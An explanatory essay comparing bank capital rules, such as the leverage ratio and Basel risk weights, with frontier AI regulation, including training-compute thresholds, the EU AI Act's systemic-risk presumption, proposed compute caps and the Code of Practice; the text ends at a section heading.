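# Detailed technical rules versus simple hard limits in AI regulation

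## Bank capital rules and frontier AI rules: the two kinds of requirement

Bank capital rules limit how far a bank may rely on borrowed money. Frontier AI rules are newer laws and bills covering the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models. Both exist because the firm that takes the risk does not bear all the losses. Depositors, taxpayers and other banks pay when a large bank collapses, and if an AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the model's developer.

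Regulators of both banks and frontier AI can use two kinds of requirement. Under the first, the legal duty depends on a measurement of the danger, such as a bank's estimate of how likely its loans are to go bad or an AI developer's tests of what its model can do. The second applies a fixed number to a crude quantity that is easy to count, such as the size of the bank or the amount of computation that went into the model. Bank regulators have argued about the right mix since the 1980s and now use both. Lawmakers began to face the choice for AI only in the 2020s, and some of them discuss it in banking terms.

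### Bank capital and the two ratios

A bank funds its loans and other assets mostly with deposits and debt. The rest is capital, the owners' stake, which equals the value of the bank's assets minus the value of its liabilities. When bankers say a bank "holds" capital of 8, they mean that its owners' money funds 8 of its assets, not that it keeps 8 in cash. If assets of 100 turn out to be worth 97, the owners bear the loss of 3 first. A bank that began with more than 3 of capital can still repay everyone else.

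Without regulation, banks would probably fund themselves with too little capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, gives two reasons: insured depositors have little cause to check whether their bank is sound, and no bank takes into account the damage its failure would do to the wider financial system. But capital, which is owners' money, is a more expensive source of funds than deposits. If regulators required banks to fund everything with capital, no bank would ever fail, but some economists expect that banks would lend too little and that business would move to firms outside the rules.

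Regulators state the requirement as a ratio, and they use two. The first scales each asset by its estimated risk:

**Risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a risk weight. In the United States, government bonds have a weight of 0%, most first mortgages 50% and most corporate loans 100%. The weight is the share of an asset's value that counts toward the sum, though people often mistake it for the share that the bank must hold as capital.

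The second ratio ignores risk:

**Leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposures**

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimums. Its standards gain legal force only when each country writes them into its own law. The Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the first ratio at no less than 8%, and its *Leverage ratio* sets the second at no less than 3%. The second ratio is only relatively simple. Its denominator, total exposures, includes derivatives and commitments that do not appear on the bank's balance sheet, and the leverage standard runs to 35 pages, about twenty of them on how to measure that denominator.

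### A worked example

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 60 in government bonds weighted at 0% and 40 in loans weighted at 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are 60 × 0 + 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the 8% rule requires capital of 1.6. The 3% leverage ratio applies to the whole 100 and requires 3. The same capital counts towards both rules, so the bank needs 3 in total, and regulators say that the leverage ratio "binds". If the loans are weighted at 100% instead, risk-weighted assets double to 40, the 8% rule requires 3.2, and that rule binds.

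| Weight on the loans | Risk-weighted assets | Capital under the 8% rule | Capital under the 3% leverage ratio | Rule that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | Leverage ratio |
| 50% | 20 | 1.6 | 3 | Leverage ratio |
| 100% | 40 | 3.2 | 3 | Risk-weighted ratio |

(The example leaves out two complications. The 8% rule accepts some long-term debt as capital and the leverage ratio does not, and banks must also keep buffers above the minimums.)

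The leverage ratio works here as a backstop, a simple requirement that still binds when the detailed one above it is wrong or has been manipulated. If the 50% weight was too low and the loans lose 6% of their value, the loss is 2.4, which makes a bank with capital of 1.6 insolvent but leaves a bank with capital of 3 with 0.6 to spare. The 3% requirement doesn't depend on the weight, so it protects the bank even if nobody knew in advance that the loans were worse than they looked. For the same reason, a bank that found a way to get the weight down from 50% to 25% would still need capital of 3. A 10% loss on the loans would still make this bank insolvent under any row of the table.

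A backstop that binds all the time also has a drawback, because it lets a bank take on much more risk without holding more capital. With the weight at 50%, the same bank could sell 35 of its bonds and lend out the proceeds. Its loans would rise from 40 to 75, but its capital requirement would stay at 3. In 2024, a stricter American version of the leverage ratio was the binding rule for five of the eight US bank groups that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, designates as important to the global financial system, according to figures from US regulators cited by the Congressional Research Service. The regulators lowered it in 2025 so that it would be "a backstop to risk-based capital requirements rather than a frequently binding constraint". As the Congressional Research Service points out, they could also have made it a backstop by raising the risk-based requirements, but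 that would not have reduced the amount of capital that banks need.

### From Basel I to Basel III

US regulators began with a simple rule in the 1980s, requiring banks to hold capital equal to a flat percentage of assets. Banks responded by moving into higher-yielding assets and into business that stayed off the balance sheet. The first international accord, Basel I, followed in 1988 with the 8% ratio and five risk weights from 0% to 100%. Every unsecured corporate loan had the same weight, however risky the borrower, so a bank had reason to shed its safest loans and keep the rest. Regulators addressed this by making the rules more detailed. In 1996, according to its own history, the Basel Committee let banks use internal models for the first time, to measure the risk of price movements in their trading. Basel II extended this approach to lending in 2004. Under its most advanced option,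 a bank estimated all the main risk figures for its loans itself, using a method its supervisor had to approve.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks had bought large amounts of highly rated mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans, sold as bonds), partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. The losses were far larger than the weights implied. Confidence in the reported ratios collapsed, and the Committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. In 2012 Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros added evidence, summarised at the time by James Kwak, that the plain leverage ratio had been the better predictor of which large banks would fail. Basel III, agreed in 2010, kept the models and added the leverage ratio as a backstop. In 2017 the Committee added an "output floor", which prevents a bank's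 risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method, whatever its models produce. In the Committee's illustration, a bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standard method gives 140. The bank must use the floor of 101.5, so the 8% rule requires capital of about 8.1 instead of 6.1. Countries have adopted the floor slowly and unevenly. A US proposal of March 2026 would further cut back the use of internal models but keep them for market risk.

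### Training compute

In AI law the crude quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* states the general finding that models trained on more compute perform better and have more advanced capabilities. Lawmakers therefore like compute as a proxy for danger, much as total assets are a proxy for a bank's potential losses.

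A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts text better. A standard approximation, which the research group Epoch AI uses in its database of models, follows from this:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

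The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the common threshold. Training on the same data twice doubles the total. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and only the active parameters count. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 10 trillion tokens, a quarter as much as the first model despite having five times as many parameters.

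The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, which is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies it to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip that can do 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of top speed, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods, one based on hardware and one on architecture, in its guidelines for companies that must report their compute under the EU's AI Act.

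The result is fairly exact for the developer, which knows its own chips and data, but outsiders can be a long way off. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a margin of about three times in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, a margin of about 31 times. Errors that large make a line at 10^25 hard to police from outside. Totals also depend on what is included. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model) separately from the main total, while the Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Two honest people could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a line. Banking has a similar problem, since its rules take those twenty pages to explain how to measure exposures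 for a single number.

### Evaluations, capability tiers and safety frameworks

Detailed AI regulation starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might check whether a model can break into a mock company network, or spend a week trying to prompt it into giving instructions it is supposed to refuse.

Developers and lawmakers attach consequences to scores on such tests by defining capability tiers, which are levels of measured dangerous ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, only vetted customers may use that ability and the model's files need much stronger protection against theft. A developer sets out its tiers in its safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses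 and limits catastrophic risk, including which dangers it tests for and what happens when a model reaches a tier.

A capability tier is roughly like a risk weight in banking rules, since it sorts models by danger and attaches heavier requirements to the more dangerous ones. A developer that designs and runs its own evaluations is much like a Basel II bank, which supplied the estimates that determined its own capital requirement. If an outside evaluator or a government body does the testing, the developer no longer supplies the results that determine its requirements, though someone still has to judge whether the test measured the right thing.

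Several laws and bills build on this approach. In the EU, providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the European Commission takes to include risks to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluations regime, and would let the government block models it found dangerous. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also introduce licensing, so that developers could not release an advanced model without approval.

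### Triggers, caps and backstops

The same number can do quite different jobs in a statute, and arguments about "simple limits" for AI often run these jobs together.

A trigger determines who must meet further duties but forbids nothing itself. US banking law has many triggers. For example, a bank may grow past $100 billion in assets, but it then becomes subject to Federal Reserve stress tests, which project the losses it would suffer in a severe recession. The EU's AI Act also uses a trigger. As Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the model's provider must then meet extra duties.

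A cap is a limit that a firm may not exceed, whatever other tests show. In 2014 the Basel Committee introduced large exposure limits, which constrain how much a bank can lose if a single borrower or trading partner suddenly fails. A bank cannot exceed the limit by arguing that a borrower is very safe. An AI cap would be a law against training a model with more than, say, 10^27 FLOP. It would apply even to developers with spotless evaluation results.

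The leverage ratio is the standard banking example of a backstop. For AI, the nearest thing in recent proposals may be a bipartisan bill of July 2026 from Representative Ted Lieu and others. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would require AI companies to be able to shut a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies. This power is a backstop because it would not depend on how the model had done in its evaluations. But it is weaker than the leverage ratio in that a bank has to meet its 3% every day, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a shutdown order works only if an official recognises the emergency in time and the switch still functions.

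A rule can be both a cap and a backstop, because "cap" describes what the rule forbids and "backstop" describes its relation to another rule. A 3% leverage ratio is in effect a cap on borrowing, because it limits a bank to exposures of about 33 times its capital, and it is a backstop because it backs up the risk-weighted rule. A compute cap that backed up a set of evaluation duties would also be both.

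Most compute thresholds in law, however, are triggers. A developer that crosses one takes on new duties but has not broken a rule. Whether those duties make anyone safer depends on what they require. Some prominent drafts also use thresholds this way. A bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would use 10^25 FLOP to define which models count as frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

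The leverage ratio is itself the requirement, and falling short of it has automatic consequences. A US bank whose leverage ratio drops below the American minimum of 4% cannot pay dividends or expand freely, and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. If its tangible equity (a narrow measure of capital) falls to 2% of its assets, regulators may eventually close it. The closest banking equivalent of the 10^25 line is therefore the $100 billion line, and the leverage ratio is the wrong precedent to cite for existing compute thresholds.

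The leverage ratio is a better precedent for a compute cap, though still an awkward one. It compares a bank's capital with its size, so a growing bank can comply indefinitely by raising more capital from its owners. Compute measures only size. AI has no agreed counterpart to capital that a developer could hold more of as its models grew, so a cap at a fixed number of FLOP would stop the growth itself.

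## The case for a simple compute limit beneath the detailed rules

Moderate supporters of compute limits want regulators to use training compute to choose which models to examine, and evaluations to decide what to do next. Others want to outlaw training above a certain amount of compute whatever the evaluations show, because they doubt that anyone can test for dangers nobody has seen yet.

### Compute as a first filter

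Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest version of the moderate view. They start from a trade-off between measures that track danger most closely, such as capability test results, which are expensive and arrive late, and cheap, early measures that track it only loosely. They propose matching the duty to the quality of the measure. A crude measure should trigger light duties that a developer can later shed, and anything burdensome or final should wait for a better measure. A compute threshold should therefore ensure that the government knows about a model and that its developer seriously studies the risks. The evaluations should then determine what the developer must do about those risks.

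Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide when closer scrutiny is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. EU law requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each of these links is loose. The last also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They argue that compute is still the best first filter available because it combines several useful properties. They were writing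 in 2024, and some of those properties have held up better than others.

Training compute's correlation with capability matters most, and it has weakened. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models get better results by using more compute each time they run (inference compute), which training compute doesn't include. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the large first stage of training. Ord's worrying example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27.

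*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they generated, to see how far extra tokens can make up for less training compute. On a test of PhD-level science questions, models trained on about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained on about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, roughly 14 times as many. (The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which doesn't match those two figures.) The gains from extra tokens also flattened out in every period. These comparisons are rough, since the models differ in age and training method as well as in compute. In a cleaner comparison, between two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget.

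On this evidence, Ord's thousandfold jump looks unlikely for now, but a tenfold one is clearly possible on some tasks. That is enough for a model below the threshold to perform like one above it, so a regulator can no longer assume that a model just under the threshold is weak. A regulator can still expect the most capable models to be above the threshold, which is enough for a first filter, and Ord does not call for abandoning thresholds either.

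Developers can still measure compute easily, but Heim and Koessler's preferred definition of it is out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as for pre-training for Grok 4. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss about half of that total. The EU's broader definition includes reinforcement learning, but leaves more room for argument about what else to count.

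The most durable advantage of a compute limit is that developers know in advance how much compute they will use. Nobody starts a training run costing millions of dollars without planning how many chips it will need. The law can therefore require strong security during training, when thieves could already steal the model. Evaluations can't trigger that requirement because the model isn't finished yet.

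Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long without looking at the customer's data or designs, whereas checking capabilities means getting access to the model. This works less well when a developer owns its data centres and there is no cloud company to ask. The wider picture is patchy too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. (Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a determined government could probably do better.)

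A compute threshold puts little burden on developers below it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, which keeps most academics and small firms out of scope. They note that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate the $7 million run would now cost about $3.5 million, so a fixed threshold exempts fewer developers as time passes.

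### The EU's presumption, step by step

The EU's AI Act builds its rules for the most advanced models on a filter of this kind. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that figure through secondary legislation, according to the text on its *Article 51* page, consolidated to July 2026.

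According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep counting compute throughout the model's life, because later training may push the total past that limit.

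The provider can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even with good safeguards, so safeguards can't rebut the presumption, though they count towards meeting the duties. The duties stay in force while the Commission considers the case. If the provider wins, they end on the day it hears the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

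The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

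The Commission doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, and expects the bar to rise as the leading models improve. This is odd for a safety rule, since a provider could have a good case for rebuttal simply because its competitors had moved ahead, even though its own model was still as dangerous as when it was trained. Ord also points out that the threshold requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. A developer could use a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

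### Caps on training and on chips

Heim and Koessler would rely on evaluations to decide what happens after the filter, but advocates of a cap would not. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button", a global system for preventing training runs above a set amount of compute. They argue that a test for dangerous capabilities finds only the dangers its designers thought of. Aviation regulators know how aircraft fail because they have decades of accident records, but advanced AI has no such history. A compute limit doesn't require anyone to identify the danger first, and it applies before the model exists.

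Much of Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal aims to make the limit physically hard to break. Chips would have tamper-proof ceilings on the operations they could perform, or would need a valid licence to run. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the buyer, and governments would control exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware isn't ready.

They also need a way to lower the limit as better algorithms make compute go further. They suggest an expert panel that would watch broad capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a known score with less compute than before. Evaluations therefore still matter under the pause button, but a bad test result might leave the limit somewhat too high for everybody rather than clear one particular model for release.

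*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and supplies a draft treaty. The institute argues that building AI far smarter than humans with current methods would probably end in human extinction. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Ruiloba Portilla says the scheme also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

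The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train several existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using current models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They accept that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The case for a cap this low depends on taking the risk of extinction seriously, and someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility will find those drawbacks hard to justify.

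The scheme is also more complicated than a single compute limit, and much more complicated than a ratio an accountant can work out. Better algorithms would let developers build stronger models under the same limit, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithm research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

Under the limit on chips, a legal, unmonitored cluster couldn't realistically break the ban, but it could pass the line for approval. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a common training precision. Sixteen of them, running at 40% of that speed, would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to reach the approval line at 10^22.

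Illegal clusters are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and asked which parts of enforcement fail first as the limit gets lower. They think that governments could still monitor declared chips, and could track new ones because very few companies make the essential parts, but that efforts to find hidden chips would break down. Satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the same assumptions as above, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A government could therefore secretly break a cap low enough to leave a large margin of safety, at least if it had kept back some chips when the agreement began.

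### The comparison with the leverage ratio, item by item

| | Leverage ratio | EU compute presumption | Training cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A bank's capital against its total exposures | Operations used to train one model | Operations used to train one model, plus chips kept in one place |
| Who measures it | The bank, under a standard definition, with supervisors checking | The developer, which reports its estimate to the Commission | Treaty authorities, with inspectors who have access to the chips |
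| What happens on breach | Limits on dividends, a plan to restore capital, eventually closure | Notification and extra duties, while training and sales continue | The training run is illegal |
| Does it bind when the detailed assessment says "safe"? | Yes | Only in part | Yes |

The two measures in the first row differ in an important way. A bank that has lent 100 can lose about 100, so its total exposures roughly limit the damage to its balance sheet. Training compute sets no such limit on harm, because a model trained on 10^25 FLOP might do none or contribute to a catastrophe, depending on what it can do and who uses it. The leverage ratio captures the possible size of a loss but ignores its probability, and compute is only loosely related to either.

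The last row matters most for the claim that a compute threshold can sit beneath the detailed rules and catch their mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold requires the developer to run evaluations, and the evaluators wrongly conclude that the model can't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions. The threshold can't catch this mistake, because the amount of compute doesn't show whether the model has that ability. The leverage ratio protected the bank even though its risk weight was mistaken, but a threshold that only triggers evaluations doesn't protect against a bad one. It protects against a different failure, in which nobody evaluates the model at all.

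The EU's version is slightly better than a pure trigger. The developer must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, and both duties apply even without a worrying test result. Nor can a developer use its safeguards to argue for an exemption. But the Act requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the Commission says that measures should be proportionate to the risk. If the evaluations understate the risk, the security that seems proportionate will be too weak.

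### Duties that would hold whatever the tests show

A true equivalent of the leverage ratio would be a law that specifies a fixed set of precautions for models above a compute threshold and requires them even if an evaluation finds the model harmless. For example, every developer training a model above 10^26 FLOP might have to keep the model's files on an isolated system, require two people to approve any copy, and be able to cut the model's access to outside networks immediately.

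Heim and Koessler reject the last part. They accept precautions based on compute, including security, but want developers to be able to drop them if evaluations later show they are unnecessary. That is sensible if the compute limit serves as a filter, and it saves money on harmless models. But an evaluation that wrongly clears a model would also switch off the precautions, removing the backstop in the case where it is useful.

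They leave some room for compromise. They say that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds, and that compute can determine even the final requirements if these affect only a few rich companies. Their example is a duty on large cloud providers to check who their customers are. Fixed security duties for a handful of the largest training runs would fit that exception quite well. These duties would cost little compared with the run itself, or at least less than wrongly stopping the model altogether.

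Such a backstop would have to cover more than security. In the pathogen example, locked-down files would stop a thief from copying the model, but the developer would put it on sale after the clean evaluation, and a customer could ask it for help. Guarding against a mistaken evaluation would therefore also take fixed limits on release, such as restricting the model to vetted customers for the first few months, or banning publication of its files, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Limits on release are far more burdensome than server security, because they keep a useful product from people who would do no harm with it. The case for applying them regardless of test results is therefore weaker, unless the threshold is very high or the evaluations are very bad.

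### Borrowing the rest of Basel

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, borrows more widely from banking. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry, as when many banks hold the same bad assets. Mehta sees a parallel in AI, where a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat its rivals', and no single company would notice the pattern. The proposal covers models that developers use internally. A government clearing house would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and three metrics would determine how strict the controls on each model should be.

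The first metric is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR:

**ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. The second metric counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

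Mehta works through an imaginary model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed little about the model's tools, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach 0.25. The regulator uses those higher figures and gets 6.4 × 10^25, which is over the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier. (All the thresholds are illustrative.) The developer has logged 1,680 hours of testing, but only 588 count after weighting, and the minimum is 1,000. The safety score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. So the developer has to isolate the model further, stop it from writing to the company's code pipeline, and pay for an independent evaluation before expanding its use. Using the higher figures when a developer discloses little is a good idea, and a regulator could adopt it without the rest of the scheme.

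Mehta matches six parts of the Basel III system with AI counterparts:

| In banking | Mehta's version for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Testing and controls scaled to the three metrics | Poorly: testing hours can't absorb a loss |
| Stricter rules for globally important banks | A stricter tier for the most consequential developers | Well: the EU's systemic-risk class is already close, though it covers models rather than firms |
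| Counter-cyclical buffers | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | In part |
| Public disclosure | Published compute, test results and incident counts | In part: no market continuously reprices a developer's risk |
| Living wills (plans for winding up a failed bank) | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | In part: a plan works only while the developer still controls every copy |
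| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Well: the UK, the US and the EU already have one |

Capital is the hardest to find an equivalent for, because it absorbs even losses that nobody foresaw. In Mehta's example, the developer would reach the minimum if the outside contractors did 841 more hours of testing. This might make the model safer if the testers found problems and the developer fixed them, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a danger the testers missed.

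The leverage ratio isn't among the six. ECAR multiplies compute by two scores that depend on an assessor's judgement, so a huge model can come out low if the assessor believes it is well contained. Mehta rightly compares ECAR to risk-weighted assets. To prevent gaming, the paper proposes a small minimum score for reach and standard tables for assigning both scores, which Mehta likens to Basel's output floor. An equivalent of the leverage ratio would be easy to add. Every model above a certain amount of raw compute could face a basic set of controls, whatever its scores for autonomy and reach.

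The counter-cyclical part has a design flaw. Banking regulators track how far lending has outgrown the economy and can require more capital during a boom. Mehta's substitute, the Capability Surge Index, tracks how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR is rising. But if every developer's models became twice as autonomous in a year, the most autonomous one would still score 1, because models are scored relative to the leader. The index would show the growth in compute but not the gain in autonomy. Mehta adds two other inputs, dangerous-capability tests and the speed of improvement on benchmarks, which would have to detect that gain instead.

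It is also unclear why the controls should relax when progress slows. Regulators release a bank's buffer in a downturn so that it can absorb losses and keep lending, but a slow year in AI doesn't make last year's models less dangerous. Mehta's main reason for relaxing the controls is that rules which loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. But Mehta also points out that AI has no central bank to provide emergency money if the buffers fail, which seems a better reason to leave the controls in place.

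## The case for detailed evaluation and risk-management duties

A compute limit treats two models alike if their developers used the same number of operations to train them. Supporters of detailed rules object that two such models can pose very different levels of danger, so any single limit will be too strict for one and too lax for the other.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same size from scratch, filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. They also resisted relearning it during up to 300 million tokens of extra training on biothreat texts. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, so a rule that counted only FLOP could not have distinguished the filtered models from the others.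 The models were small, at roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the filtered ones could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Suppose a law caps training at 10^26 FLOP. One developer wants to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model for materials science, with filtered data and access only for vetted laboratories. Another uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP, trains its model heavily on hacking exercises and publishes the model files for anyone to download. The cap would stop the first project and permit the second. Lowering it far enough to stop the second would also stop many harmless projects.

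A compute cap also gives no credit for safeguards. A developer that pays for data filtering or slow, careful release may use no more compute than one that does neither. Basel I had a similar flaw, because it gave all corporate loans the same risk weight. If a compute cap counts all training, as the EU's definition does, training a model to refuse dangerous requests uses up part of the allowance. A rule based on how dangerous a model is would reward careful developers, but only if that danger can be measured.

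### The EU duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act contains some hard limits. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. For the most capable models, though, it relies on detailed duties. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, secure their models, report serious incidents, and evaluate the models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

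The article is too short for a company to work out from it which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a provider first writes a safety framework and then takes each model through a series of steps.

The provider must first identify risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

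For each risk, the provider then sets tiers, which must be measurable and defined at least partly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the provider decides in advance how to handle a stronger model. The provider also explains which tiers it considers acceptable and adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed.

Under the Code, testers should then try hard to bring out a model's abilities, as a determined attacker would, and combine the results with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Safeguards might include filtering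 training data, monitoring requests or releasing the model in stages, and they must withstand attempts to get around them.

A separate commitment covers the security of the model's files. The provider names the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and its own staff, and chooses security measures to stop them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anyone can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption depends on comparing models' capabilities, so a FLOP count could not support it.

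Before selling the model, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a report on all this, but it does not have to wait for approval. Once the model is in use, the deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model's files, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

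The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are binding. A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't must satisfy the Commission some other way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026. The signatories listed by the Commission in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Meta must still meet the duties for any model in this class that it sells in the EU.

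The Code sets out detailed procedures but leaves outcomes fairly open. For example, it requires a provider to set a cyber risk tier but does not specify how much hacking ability is too much. Two signatories could therefore follow every step and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

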